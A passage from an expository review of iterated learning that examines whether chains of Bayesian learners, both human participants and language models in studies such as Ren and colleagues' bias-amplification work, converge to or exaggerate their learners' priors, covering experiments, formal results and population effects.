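If the learners sample from their posterior, the prior parameter that best fits the chains is 0.026. A learner with this prior who hears a word three times out of ten will estimate its share at 30.1% on average, which an experiment of this size could not distinguish from plain copying. But before any observations, the same prior gives a 93% probability that an object will get only one name in ten namings. The prior is weak in that a few observations override it, but without observations it strongly favors a single name. Reali and Griffiths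 stress the weakness and conclude that weak biases can have strong effects. On the sampling account, the chain revealed the bias without strengthening it, because the influence of the initial data faded as the language passed from learner to learner.

However, Reali and Griffiths fitted the prior's parameter *a* to the chains and had no separate measurement of it, so it is circular to say that the chains converged to this prior. The estimate also depends on how we assume learners turn a posterior into an answer. If they always choose the single best estimate, the best-fitting value of *a* becomes 0.045. Assuming that learners sample from the posterior fitted better, giving the next observed count a typical probability of 0.41, compared with 0.30 if they choose the single best estimate.

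Even the sampling model does not explain how quickly the variation disappeared. In that model, the chance that two namings of the same object use different words falls by only about 19% per generation, and a smaller value of a would not speed this up. Under the model, more than a quarter of the 60 pairs should still have been mixed in the fourth generation, but none were.

One possible explanation is that the learners had different priors. In the first experiment, six of the 30 participants used a single word for every object. If one person in five does this, about 59% of chains will include such a person in the first four generations, and everyone after that person will hear no variation. A few strict regularisers could account for much of the speed, even if most people had little bias.

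To check whether the procedure itself pushes answers to extremes, Reali and Griffiths ran another ten chains of five people, this time with coins. Each participant watched ten flips and predicted the next ten, and the next participant then saw a sequence with the predicted numbers of heads and tails. The first sequence in each chain had nine heads and one tail, or the reverse, which the experimenter arranged by secretly switching to a two-headed or two-tailed coin.

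Nine of the ten chains moved toward an even split. In the tenth, the first participant predicted ten tails and later participants also made extreme predictions. The best-fitting value of a was 4.38, which favours even mixtures. This is good evidence that the procedure does not by itself remove variation. Reali and Griffiths fitted this value to the chains too, but they had predicted the direction, reasoning that people have experience of fair coins.

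### Everyday quantities

Lewandowsky and colleagues found a way to compare the end of a chain with information from outside the experiment. They asked 35 people in Australia and the United States questions such as to what age they would expect a 39-year-old man to live. If a participant answered 78, the next question in that chain gave an age picked at random between 0 and 78. In the theorem's terms, the total life span is the hypothesis and the current age is the data.

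Each participant gave 20 answers about each of eight quantities, including human life spans, film earnings, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns and cake baking times. The computer mixed the questions together, and each chain started from one of five seeds. The real distributions of most of these quantities are known, and they differ in shape. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve, while most films earn little and a few earn a great deal.

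The seed stopped making a detectable difference after one to four trials. This probably overstates how quickly the chains converged, because there were only about seven people per seed and the researchers used a strict significance threshold, so they could have missed moderate differences.

For six of the quantities, the researchers pooled every participant's last ten answers and compared them with the real distribution. The pooled answers often had roughly the right shape, but their spread was wrong for pharaohs' reigns and film takings, and their shape was off for film running times and baking times. The fit improved when the researchers compared the pooled answers with those a Bayesian learner would have given to the same questions. These predictions explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the pooled distributions. This comparison adjusts for the small number of trials, but it also makes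 the test easier, because the questions depended on the participants' own earlier answers.

The experiment also tested a rival explanation by Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, who had proposed that each person remembers only a couple of examples, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and answers with the smallest one that is still possible. As a group, such people can seem to know the whole distribution even though none of them does. In a chain, a person like this would soon give the same answer every time, but the participants mostly did not. In the last ten trials, a higher number in the question still led to a higher answer on average for all six quantities. The Bayesian model's average error was 11.1, against 30.1 for the rival model with two remembered examples, although the rival did slightly better on poems and life spans.

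This experiment is the closest of the group to an independent test, because it compares the chains with a standard that was not derived from them. But that standard is the true distribution of each quantity, which may differ from what the participants believed. For the pharaohs, the chain missed the true distribution, and the data don't show why. The chain may have ended exactly at the participants' prior, if they had mistaken ideas about ancient Egypt, or it may have ended somewhere else.

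### Reproducing what one heard

Xu and Griffiths returned to serial reproduction, Bartlett's method, in 2010. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths used it in a large online game of telephone, in which each participant listened to a recorded sentence and repeated it for the next participant (*Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, 2021).

Here the hypothesis is what the speaker said and the data are the sounds that reached the listener. In an example from Meylan and colleagues, someone hears "I bought a bear at the farmers' market". The sound fits "bear" perfectly (a likelihood of 1) and "pear" a little less well (0.8). But the listener gives "pear" a prior of 0.9 in that sentence and "bear" only 0.1. The posterior for "pear" is therefore 0.88, so the listener will probably pass on a sentence about a pear.

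The researchers compared the changes people made with the predictions of several language models trained on separate collections of text and speech. The models that represented the abstract structure of the preceding words, such as how they group into grammatical phrases, predicted the changes best.

These models came from outside the chains, but they did not measure the prior. Meylan and colleagues argue that no existing collection of text reliably shows what listeners expect, so they used the chains to judge the models. This assumes the convergence result rather than testing it. They also note that sentences from a chain too short to converge can still be useful, because they will have moved toward what listeners expect.

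### The circularity objection

If the prior is defined as wherever the chain ends up, the claim that chains end at the prior is true by definition. None of the experiments is fully circular in this way, but the word-frequency result comes close.

Lewandowsky and colleagues raise the objection that fatigue could explain their own earlier results. Researchers had inferred the prior from how easily people learn each hypothesis, so a chain that drifted toward the easiest hypothesis would appear to confirm the theory even if the participants were only getting tired. They reply that the same participants' answers, given in the same session, were distributed very differently for different quantities, whereas tired people should have drifted to similar answers on everything.

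That deals with fatigue. A more general problem is that an experimenter sees only a person's answers, which depend both on the prior and on how the person turns a posterior into an answer. This is why Reali and Griffiths could get two values of a from the same chains. Lewandowsky and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the prior and the response rule separately, so the data cannot fully identify either. They claim only that whatever people are doing is equivalent to using the correct prior and sampling from the posterior. This is enough to predict how similar chains will behave in the same task, but it does not establish that people actually have such a prior.

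Much of the evidence is unaffected by the objection. Experimenters did not need to estimate any prior to see that chains lose the influence of their seeds, because chains with very different starting points arrived at similar answers. The category experiments also showed that people's preferences on single trials can predict the course of a whole chain. A stricter test would measure people's judgments before they have seen any data, using the same task and response format, and then run the chain.

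### Moral and social judgments

The evidence that chains converge to a prior comes mainly from experiments on perception, memory, categories and language. None of these experiments asked people whether an act was wrong, which of two answers was better or whether a remark was offensive, though Kenny Smith's encyclopedia entry *Iterated Learning* (2025) lists social stereotypes, alongside language and music, among the things people pass on through iterated learning.

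The finding that chains converge to learners' priors may not carry over easily to judgments of value. Researchers could compare the life-span estimates at the end of a chain with public records, but no such records exist for how offensive a remark is. People also disagree more about values than about which line best fits a set of points, so it is riskier to assume a shared prior. AI labelers mostly make value judgments, so these experiments are a less direct guide to chains of AI labelers than one would expect from the shared mathematics.

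The tasks also gave participants little reason to resist their own inclinations, since they could not discover any answer that worked better than another. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a later experiment by Thompson and Griffiths in which participants' existing biases conflicted with improvements they had found for themselves, and the chains settled on a compromise between the two.

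## The case that a chain exaggerates its learners' prior

The theorem that a chain ends at its learners' prior holds only for learners who sample. Sampling can seem an odd way to learn, because a learner who is 90% sure of one rule will still adopt another one time in ten. A maximising learner, who always takes the most probable hypothesis, has the best chance of matching the teacher. Griffiths and Kalish also analysed maximising learners, and pointed out that the gradual weight adjustment that trains neural networks can be interpreted as a form of maximising.

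When learners maximise, the chain generally doesn't converge to the prior. The favoured hypothesis often becomes far more common than its prior probability, so a slight preference in each learner leads nearly all of the chain to adopt it.

### Two rules and maximising learners

Labeling rules A and B from earlier disagree about every example. Learners give A a prior of 0.7, and teachers err one time in ten. In the first case, each teacher passes on one label. A single B label is enough to outweigh the prior, so a maximising learner adopts whichever rule the label fits. It adopts a different rule from its teacher's only when the teacher errs. The chain therefore switches in either direction with probability 0.1, and the long-run share of A is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. In this case, maximising removes the effect of the learners' prior instead of exaggerating it.

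With two labels the result is very different.

| Labels seen | Probability if the teacher follows A | Probability if the teacher follows B | Posterior of A, prior 0.7 | Posterior of A, prior 0.55 | Rule adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two A labels | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.990 | A |
| One of each | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.55 | A |
| Two B labels | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.028 | 0.015 | B |

A learner with an A teacher switches to B only after two errors in a row, which has probability 0.01. A learner with a B teacher switches to A after one or two errors, which has probability 0.19. The long-run share of A is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01) = 0.95.

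A prior of 0.55 gives the same 0.95, because the learner makes the same choice in every row of the table. Two labels that agree outweigh either prior, and two that disagree cancel out, so the learner then chooses A however slightly the prior favours it. Every prior from just above 0.5 to just under 0.988 leads to the same choices and the same end point. If the prior for A drops to 0.45, learners choose B when the labels disagree and the share of A falls to 0.05, so unless the prior is very strong, the end point depends only on which rule it favours.

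With three labels a tie is impossible and the share goes back to 0.5, while with four it is 0.93. This alternation is an artefact of an example in which every label carries the same weight. In Griffiths and Kalish's version the two rules agree about some examples, and a label on one of those tells the learner nothing. A sampling learner would then adopt A 70% of the time, but a maximising learner always adopts it. If s is the proportion of examples on which the rules agree and ε is the error rate, the long-run share of A with one label is

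(s + (1 − s)ε) / (s + 2(1 − s)ε)

This formula does not include the prior and holds for any prior between 0.5 and 1 − ε. When the rules agree on half the examples, the share of A is 0.92 with an error rate of 0.1 and 0.99 with an error rate of 0.01. The share is exaggerated because uninformative data always benefit A, the favoured rule. Errors reduce the exaggeration by sometimes moving learners away from A.

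If the prior for A is above 1 − ε, one label is never enough to make a learner adopt B, so every learner from the first generation on adopts rule A.

Many maximising chains exaggerate their learners' prior, but maximising can also weaken a strong preference. Learners with a prior of 0.89 who see one label, always on a disputed example, end at 0.5. In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) caution that the relation between learners' biases and the structure of languages is not straightforward, although weak biases can have strong effects as they accumulate.

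### Between sampling and maximising

Sampling and maximising are two ends of a scale. Suppose a learner raises each posterior probability to a power r, rescales the results to sum to one, and then samples. When r is 1, this is ordinary sampling, and as r grows, the learner behaves more like a maximiser. With two labels per generation, the long-run share of A is as follows.

| Power r | Prior for A of 0.7 | Prior for A of 0.55 |
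|---|---|---|
| 1 (sampling) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Maximising | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Any power above 1 exaggerates both priors in this example, but the strength of the prior stops mattering only when learners always pick the best hypothesis. If they mostly pick it but occasionally lapse, a prior of 0.55 still leads to a quite different result from a prior of 0.7. The claim that chains exaggerate the prior therefore holds much more widely than the claim that only the ordering of the hypotheses matters.

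### The link to expectation-maximization

Griffiths and Kalish matched maximising learners to an existing statistical algorithm, as they had with sampling learners. Expectation-maximization, or EM, estimates unknown quantities when part of the data is missing. Suppose a statistician has points from several clusters and doesn't know which point came from which cluster. Either the memberships or the cluster locations would be easy to estimate if the other were known. EM therefore works out the probable memberships from its current estimate of the locations, picks the locations that best fit those memberships, and repeats. A variant called stochastic EM fills in the missing data with a single random draw each time.

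A chain of maximising learners carries out stochastic EM, with the transmitted data as the missing data. The teacher draws data at random from its hypothesis, and the learner picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability given those data. Because a chain has no fixed observations, unlike an ordinary EM problem, only the prior is left to maximise. The chain's long-run distribution should therefore be centred roughly on the hypothesis with the highest prior, with a spread that depends on how often hypotheses change from one generation to the next.

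This is only a rough guide. Griffiths and Kalish reported that statisticians had no explicit results for the long-run behaviour of stochastic EM when the hypotheses are discrete, as rules A and B are. They also noted that ordinary EM can settle on a hypothesis other than the best one in such cases. The guide helps little with the even split with one label, for example, where the chain is no more likely to be at the favoured rule than at the other.

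### Weak biases and regular languages

The sampling theorem raised the suspicion that the structure in Kirby's early simulations came from the learning programs rather than the bottleneck. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, questions this because very different kinds of program had produced similar results and the size of the bottleneck had affected the results.

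Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, argued that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universals, meaning features that all or nearly all languages share. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths set out the model in a conference paper with the same title. A language in this model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes. The University of Edinburgh's *Simulating Language 2015, lecture 13 pre-reading* (2015) suggests thinking of the meanings as verbs and the classes as ways of forming the past tense. Of the 256 possible languages, four are wholly regular, treating all four verbs alike, and 24 are wholly irregular, treating each verb differently.

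The learners slightly expect verbs to behave alike. One can picture the prior as assigning classes to verbs one at a time. Once the first verb has a class, the second joins it with probability 11/41, against 10/41 for each of the other three classes. The third and fourth verbs are also slightly more likely to join a given class already in use than a given unused one. As a result, any one regular language is only about 1.7 times as probable as any one irregular language. Teachers err 5% of the time, and learners choose the language with the highest posterior probability.

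| | One wholly regular language | One wholly irregular language | All four regular languages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.00579 | 0.00338 | 2.3% |
| Long run, ten examples passed on | 0.145 | 0.0000335 | 58% |
| Long run, six examples | 0.175 | 0.0000112 | 70% |
| Long run, three examples | 0.209 | 0 | 84% |

A chain of sampling learners would have spent 2.3% of its time at regular languages in every row. With maximising learners, regular languages dominate, and more so as the bottleneck tightens. A learner who hears fewer examples has more verbs left to fill in, and a maximising learner always assigns them the class that makes the whole language most probable. The last row contains a zero because three examples can reveal at most three classes, and the learner will put an unheard verb into a class it has already heard instead of inventing a fourth.

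Dowman and colleagues also found that the strength of the bias often had no effect on the final distribution, provided that the ordering of the languages stayed the same. In the lecture slides *Simulating Language 8*, Kirby compares a strong prior, under which a regular language is 24 times as probable as an irregular one, with a very weak prior, under which it is about 1.16 times as probable. Kirby concludes that the strength of a universal is independent of the strength of the innate preference behind it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues that linguists therefore cannot infer a strong innate constraint in favour of a feature from its presence in nearly every language. Some bias is still necessary, since no language came out clearly ahead when Dowman and colleagues gave every language the same prior.

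The model also accounts for the irregularity of common verbs in real languages. The ten most common English verbs, for example, are all irregular in the past tense. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more often irregular, because learners heard them often enough to learn an exception. The model's prior is the same for common and rare verbs, so a chain of sampling learners would make both irregular equally often. The link between frequency and irregularity therefore counts in favour of maximising, although a sampling learner whose prior already included that link could produce the same pattern.

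Smith and Kirby present the 2005 and 2007 papers as alternative claims about the relation between innate bias and linguistic structure in *Natural Selection for Communication Favours the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure*. The two results are mathematically compatible, since they differ only in the rule the learner uses to turn a posterior into a choice. The dispute is over which rule real learners follow. Reali and Griffiths's word-frequency chains fitted sampling better than choosing the single best estimate, but they also lost variation faster than the sampling model predicted.

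### The same bias in one generation, different results after many

An experiment in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) illustrates how hard it is to predict a chain from a single generation. The researchers tested 512 people online. Some watched marbles of two colours come out of a container, and others saw an object named with one of two words. Each person then produced ten draws for each container or ten namings for each object. Half of the conditions involved one container or object, and half involved six at once, which is harder to keep track of.

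The researchers used entropy to measure how much variation people removed. Entropy is 1 bit for an even split between two words and 0 when one word is always used. People removed almost nothing when they tracked one container. On average, they removed 0.17 bits with six containers, 0.19 bits with one object, and 0.36 bits with six objects. The results for six containers and one object are statistically indistinguishable, although memory load produced the first and the use of words produced the second.

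Ferdinand and colleagues then asked whether these two conditions would lead to the same regularity in a long chain. They worked out how often people in each condition turned each possible split, from 0–10 to 10–0, into every other split, and calculated the stationary distribution from those frequencies rather than running chains. They concluded that one should not expect a one-to-one correspondence between how much individual learners regularise and how regular the language becomes over time.

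A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all languages start out regular. In one population, learners make 20% of irregular languages regular and 10% of regular ones irregular. In another, the figures are 11% and 1%. In both, the share of regular languages rises by five percentage points in the first generation, but in the long run it reaches 67% in the first population and 92% in the second. The long-run share depends heavily on how often learners make regular languages irregular, which the average change over one generation doesn't show.

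That return rate is also the hardest part to measure. In the condition with one object, none of the 32 people who heard only one word ever used the other. If the true rate were zero, a chain that reached a fully regular language would never leave it. The researchers added a small constant to every entry in their tables, so the projected chance of leaving that state comes entirely from the constant. The general conclusion still holds, but the exact long-run figures are less reliable.

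The experiment also provides evidence on whether people exaggerate when they form a belief or when they act on it. After producing their own namings or draws, participants estimated the proportions they had originally seen. These estimates showed no bias toward regularity in any condition, but the namings and draws were more regular than the estimates. This is roughly what we would expect if people hold a fairly accurate belief but favor the likelier answer when they respond. Other habits, such as repeating one's last answer, could also make responses more regular.

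### The argument for language models

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the maximising account to language models. It divides each generation into three phases: the model learns from its predecessor's examples, refines what it has learned through some task or check, and produces examples for its successor. The refinement phase rules out hypotheses that fail that task or check.

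In Proposition 1, they state that when Bayesian learners share a prior and maximise, every learner's belief concentrates on a single hypothesis after enough generations. This hypothesis is a stationary point of the prior, such as a local maximum, among the hypotheses that pass the check. In the text, they make the stronger claim that a chain with no check converges to the hypothesis with the highest prior. The proof uses the link to EM that Griffiths and Kalish found.

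The proposition needs care when the hypotheses are discrete, as the two-rule example shows. The proof assumes that each batch of data represents the teacher's hypothesis well. If a teacher follows B, a perfectly representative batch of ten labels has nine B labels and one A label, and a learner with a prior of 0.7 for A will adopt B after seeing it. The next learner will do the same, so the chain never leaves B. If the batches are small, chance variation does move the chain, but many such chains settle into a distribution, such as 95% A and 5% B, while each one keeps switching between the rules. The chain does not move permanently to the favoured rule in either case. The result is more plausible for hypotheses that vary continuously, such as how often to prefer the longer answer, because each learner can shift slightly toward the peak of the prior.

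Ren and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that very large batches slow the chain because the data overwhelm the prior in each generation. They also say that exaggeration can help or harm. If a model slightly favours a good rule over a bad one, iteration can make the good rule dominant while leaving variety in the outputs that the rule allows. But iteration will also eliminate a good rule if the model slightly favours another good one.

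### Does a model pick one hypothesis or average over many?

Proposition 2 is supposed to connect the theory to actual language models. It concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt without a change to its weights. According to the proposition, if another copy of the same model wrote the examples, the model in effect picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior and generates new examples from it.

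This appears to conflict with Griffiths and Kalish's analysis. On a Bayesian reading, a model that predicts new examples from old ones averages over hypotheses, and a chain of averaging learners produces the same distribution of data as a chain of sampling learners. A chain of these models should therefore converge to the prior predictive distribution without exaggerating the prior.

The proof in Ren and colleagues' appendix in fact starts from the averaging formula:

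P(new data | old data) = Σ_h P(new data | h) × P(h | old data)

The proof then compares every hypothesis with the one that generated the old data. As the number of examples grows, the likelihood of each other hypothesis becomes negligible by comparison, a result from earlier work by Xie and colleagues on in-context learning. In the limit, only one term of the sum remains, so the average becomes the prediction of a single hypothesis.

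As a limit this is reasonable, provided that the examples distinguish the hypotheses. But the surviving hypothesis is the teacher's, whatever its nonzero prior probability. A learner in this limit copies its teacher exactly, so a chain of such learners never drifts. The proof then equates the surviving hypothesis with the one the learner finds most probable. These are the same when the data are unlimited but can differ when the data are sparse or ambiguous, which is the only time the prior can influence the choice. So the condition that makes Proposition 2 true also removes the exaggeration that Proposition 1 describes.

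A concentrated posterior therefore makes the two analyses agree only in the short run. In the two-rule example with ten labels, an even split occurs only about once in 670 batches, so sampling, averaging and maximising learners nearly always do the same thing. The long-run share of A is still 0.70 for sampling and averaging learners and 0.92 for maximising learners, because the chain changes mainly on the rare batches that leave the rule uncertain.

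Low temperature is a better candidate. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and lowering it below 1 in effect raises the model's probabilities to a power above 1, so a temperature of 0.1 raises them to the power of 10. If the model first writes down a rule and then follows it, a low temperature brings its choice close to maximising, which means picking the most probable rule. The match isn't exact, because temperature applies to each word or word fragment in turn and not to the rule as a whole.

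If the model never states a rule, low temperature instead makes the new examples more typical with each generation, without the model committing to any one hypothesis. This could also exaggerate a leaning, but neither proposition describes it.

### Rule induction with a planted bias

Ren and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B. These models, from 2023 and early 2024, are now several generations old, so the results are best read as a historical test of the theory. The models had to work out which of five objects switch on a light. A rule marks each object as on, off or undetermined, which allows 243 rules. In each generation of the chain, the model read a few examples, wrote down a rule and used it to produce examples for the next generation.

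The entropy of the models' distributions over rules fell almost to zero as the chain went on, and faster at lower temperatures. This fits Proposition 1, but it shows only that the models became certain of a rule, as any learner will if its teacher produces enough clean examples. We can't tell from the entropy whether the models had favoured that rule from the start.

To test that, the researchers planted a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the prompt. They varied the strength of the bias across six versions of the prompt. The true rule did not determine whether the screen was on or off. Chains moved toward "off" faster when the bias was stronger, and the bias swayed them more easily when the examples gave weaker evidence for the true rule. In the weak-evidence condition, the probability of "off" approached 1 under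 five of the six prompts, so this happened with at least two of the three mildest prompts.

This is the paper's best evidence for exaggeration, because a mild push ended in near-certainty. But the researchers could not measure the prior, since the model needed at least one example before it could propose a rule. The planted sentence is also an instruction repeated in every generation, so the model may simply have obeyed it. The model's graded response to the six prompts fits a learner somewhere between sampling and maximising better than a strict maximiser, although some prompts may have changed which rule the model favoured.

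In a further experiment, the chains started with eight examples that fitted two rules, one of which had the screen off. The researchers treated that rule as the target and the planted bias as helpful. They compared a plain chain with chains that checked the rule against the original eight examples. Either the model reviewed its own rule, or an external program tested it and reported the errors.

| Model and method | Original examples predicted correctly, out of 8 | Final rule has the screen off | Final rule has the screen off and fits all 8 |
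|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (older version), no check | 4.8 | 70% | 15% |
| with self-check | 7.0 | 40% | 20% |
| with external check | 7.7 | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 (newer version), no check | 5.6 | 80% | 0% |
| with self-check | 6.6 | 95% | 35% |
| with external check | 7.4 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, no check | 6.4 | 90% | 30% |
| with self-check | 7.0 | 60% | 15% |
| with external check | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |
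| Mixtral 8x7B, no check | 5.5 | 20% | 10% |
| with external check | 6.5 | 30% | 30% |

Without a check, the chains lost much of what the models had learned from the original examples. The external check helped every model. The self-check had mixed results, and Claude 3 Haiku was less likely to reach the target rule with it than with no check. Mixtral has no self-check result because it too often failed to follow the instructions.

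Mixtral is also an exception to the claim that chains amplify the planted bias. Only 20% of its unchecked chains ended with the screen off, less than the one third expected from random guessing among the three options. Each setting had only ten target rules, so differences of 10 or 20 percentage points may be due to chance.

### Acronyms

In the last of these in-context experiments, the model saw 20 acronyms with the words they stood for and wrote 20 more, without ever stating a rule. The new acronyms became the examples for the next generation. Ren and colleagues called an acronym easy if it was also one of the 60,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English, and they expected models to favour easy acronyms. The chains started with two to ten easy acronyms out of 20.

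| Easy acronyms among the first 20 | Final share of easy acronyms, plain chain | Final share when only hard examples pass forward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (10%) | 44% | 22% |
| 4 (20%) | 94% | 25% |
| 6 (30%) | 93% | 45% |
| 8 (40%) | 98% | 34% |
| 10 (50%) | 96% | 50% |

In the plain chains, the share of easy acronyms rose sharply from every starting point. Passing only hard examples forward kept it much lower. Ren and colleagues write that this filter pushed the share below its starting level, but in their figures that happened for only one of the five starting points. For three of the others, the share still rose despite the filter.

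Ren and colleagues interpret the plain chains as amplifying a bias in the prior, but the sampling theorem could explain them equally well. A chain that climbs from 20% to 94% easy acronyms has converged to the prior predictive distribution if the model would write about 95% easy acronyms with no examples to imitate. If the model would write only 60%, the chain has exaggerated the prior. Prompting the model for acronyms without examples, at the same temperature, would have estimated that percentage directly, but Ren and colleagues report no such estimate.

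## The case that the end point depends on more than the prior

The theory so far assumes that learners, whether they sample or maximise, have one teacher each, share a prior, receive the same amount of data in every generation and learn only from what their teacher passes on. Changing any of these conditions can move a chain's end point or stop the chain from reaching it. A defender of the theorem has a good reply when the change brings in outside information. But learning from several teachers, or mixing learners with different priors, moves the end point without adding any.

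### Several teachers

*Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) models a very large population with two competing grammars. Each grammar has its own characteristic utterance, and speakers produce the wrong one 5% of the time. A learner hears a few utterances and samples one grammar from its posterior. The share of each grammar converges to its prior when all the utterances a learner hears come from one randomly chosen speaker, as Griffiths and Kalish had proved, but usually doesn't when each utterance can come from a different speaker.

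This happens because learners treat a mixed sample as if one speaker had produced it. Suppose a learner hears two utterances that fit the first grammar and one that fits the second. If a single speaker had produced all three, the sample would be 19 times as probable under the first grammar as under the second (0.95/0.05). A learner with no prior preference therefore adopts the first grammar 95% of the time, although only 67% of the sample supported it. This favors the more common grammar in every generation.

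Smith started populations with equal shares of the two grammars and calculated where they settled. The table gives the final share of the grammar that the prior favours.

| Prior for the favoured grammar | 1 utterance | 2 utterances | 3 utterances | 5 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

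A single utterance can have only one speaker, so the first column reproduces the prior. With three or more utterances, the strength of the prior hardly matters. More data increases the exaggeration here, whereas it reduced the exaggeration for the maximising learners in the model of regular and irregular verbs.

The end point also depends on the seed. With a prior of 0.6 and three utterances, the favoured grammar prevails only if at least about 45% of the population starts with it. Otherwise the rival takes over, and the favoured grammar settles at about 3%. In a finite population, chance would eventually shift the population from one outcome to the other, so the seed's influence would last a very long time but not forever.

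Smith repeated the exercise with 27 languages that assign three meanings to three classes of signal, under a prior that favours regular languages. One language came to dominate once each learner heard roughly six utterances. Some languages with high or middling prior probability ended up rarer than those with the lowest, so an observer could not have inferred even the order of the prior probabilities from the outcome.

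Two learners per generation can be enough to move the long-run distribution away from the prior. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found this with sampling learners when both learners in each generation received the combined output of the previous pair. The gap from the prior was small when the prior was weak and the hypotheses made similar predictions. Ferdinand and Zuidema explain that the data come from a mixture of two hypotheses, which is not among the hypotheses the learners consider. Two maximising learners with the same prior and data almost always choose the same hypothesis, so they behave like one maximising learner who produces twice as much data.

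Learners who estimate a continuous quantity respond differently to a mixed sample because they can settle on a value in between. Kirby and Sonderegger (2015), in *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change*, modelled the pronunciation of a vowel that shifts slightly toward a neighbouring vowel whenever people speak. (This is James Kirby, not the Kirby of the early simulations.) When learners had no prior, differences between speakers grew without limit if each learner had one teacher, but settled at a fixed level if each had two or more.

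When they gave the learners a bell-shaped prior, the average pronunciation settled at the same value however many teachers there were. That value was not the centre of the prior. It lay away from the centre by

λ × n × τ² / σ²

where λ is the average shift in each utterance, n is the number of examples, τ² is the variance of the prior and σ² is the variance that learners expect in the sounds. If the prior's variance is a tenth of the sounds' variance and each learner hears 100 examples, the average ends up ten shifts away from what the prior favours. The learners do not know about the shift, so they take it for part of the teacher's pronunciation, and the more examples they hear, the more they trust it. A small systematic error in transmission can therefore do more to determine the end point than the prior does.

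### Learners with different priors

If learners have different priors, there is no single prior for the chain to converge to. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) found in four simulation studies and an experiment that the chain often doesn't end at the average of the learners' priors. Learners with the strongest biases had a disproportionate influence, and the outcome could differ from what every individual believed. The same thing happened when learners shared a prior but made different assumptions about how the data arise.

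The example of two labeling rules helps explain why. Suppose each teacher passes on one label, which is wrong one time in ten. Nine learners in ten have no preference between the rules, one in ten gives rule A a prior of 0.99, and the two kinds are placed in the chain at random. An undecided learner switches the chain between rules with probability 0.18 in either direction. A biased learner switches it from B to A with probability 0.92 and from A to B with probability 0.009. So undecided learners mostly keep the teacher's rule, while biased learners mostly adopt A whichever rule the teacher held.

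With two hypotheses and sampling learners, the long-run share of A is a weighted average of the learners' priors. The weight of each kind of learner is its share of the population multiplied by the sum of its two switching probabilities. That sum is 0.36 for an undecided learner and 0.93 for a biased one, so each biased learner has about 2.6 times the weight of an undecided one.

| Labels passed on | Average prior for A | Long-run share of A if one learner in ten has a prior of 0.99 | Long-run share of A if one learner in ten is certain of A |
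|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

With ten labels (the last column), an undecided learner copies its teacher's rule about 999 times in 1,000. Once a learner who is certain of A has switched the chain to A, almost nothing switches it back, so these learners, a tenth of the total, determine the rule for everyone. The distortion depends on an imbalance between the two sides, because equal numbers of equally biased learners would cancel out.

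Ferdinand and Zuidema had earlier reported a simpler result for sampling learners. In their simulations, each generation contained the same mix of learners with different priors, and the outcome was the average of what each kind of learner would have reached in a population of its own. This result does not hold in general. Suppose each generation has one undecided learner and one who is certain of A. Each produces one label, and both learners in the next generation see both labels. Averaging predicts that A will make up 75% of the rules the learners hold, but the actual figure is 91%.

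This matters more in practice the more people differ. Navarro and colleagues argue that large differences are normal, because people vary in memory, attention and past experience. They conclude that where differences are large, researchers cannot use chains to measure people's biases. A chain would still stop depending on its seed and settle into a steady pattern, so the experimenter may not be able to tell from its behaviour that the pattern reflects a minority.

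### Things to talk about

The things people talk about may affect their language. Griffiths and Kalish's proof rules this out by assuming that no language implies anything about which objects or events are common. Under that assumption, a learner who sees objects without hearing words for them learns nothing about the language.

In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, Perfors and Navarro (2011) dropped this assumption. Suppose one possible language has words for large and small, and another has words for dark and light. A learner who notices that objects come in two distinct sizes, but in every shade of grey, may expect the size language before hearing any of it.

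Write x for the set of objects that a learner sees and Q(x) for the probability of seeing that set. Perfors and Navarro derived that the long-run probability of a language h is approximately

Σ_x P(h | x) × Q(x)

In the long run, the probability that the chain produces a language h is the learners' average belief in h after they have seen the objects x but before they have heard any words. The derivation follows the original proof, with P(h | x) in place of the prior P(h). The result holds approximately when each learner sees a representative set of objects, so that P(h | x) is close to its average.

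Suppose learners give the size language a prior of 0.3 and the shade language 0.7, and the objects they see are always four times as probable under the size language. The chain ends with the size language 63% of the time. If learners see a second, equally informative set of objects, this rises to 87%. If they see no objects, it falls to 30%, which matches the prior. These differences come from the objects alone, without anyone outside the chain telling the learners which words are right.

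Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with squares that varied in size and shade. In one condition the sizes fell into two clusters, in another the shades did, and in a control condition both varied evenly. Each condition had two chains of 20 people. The first person in each chain learned 36 random words for 36 squares, and each later person learned the words the previous person had typed. The researchers scored the final languages with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

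| Condition | Match with a split by size | Match with a split by shade |
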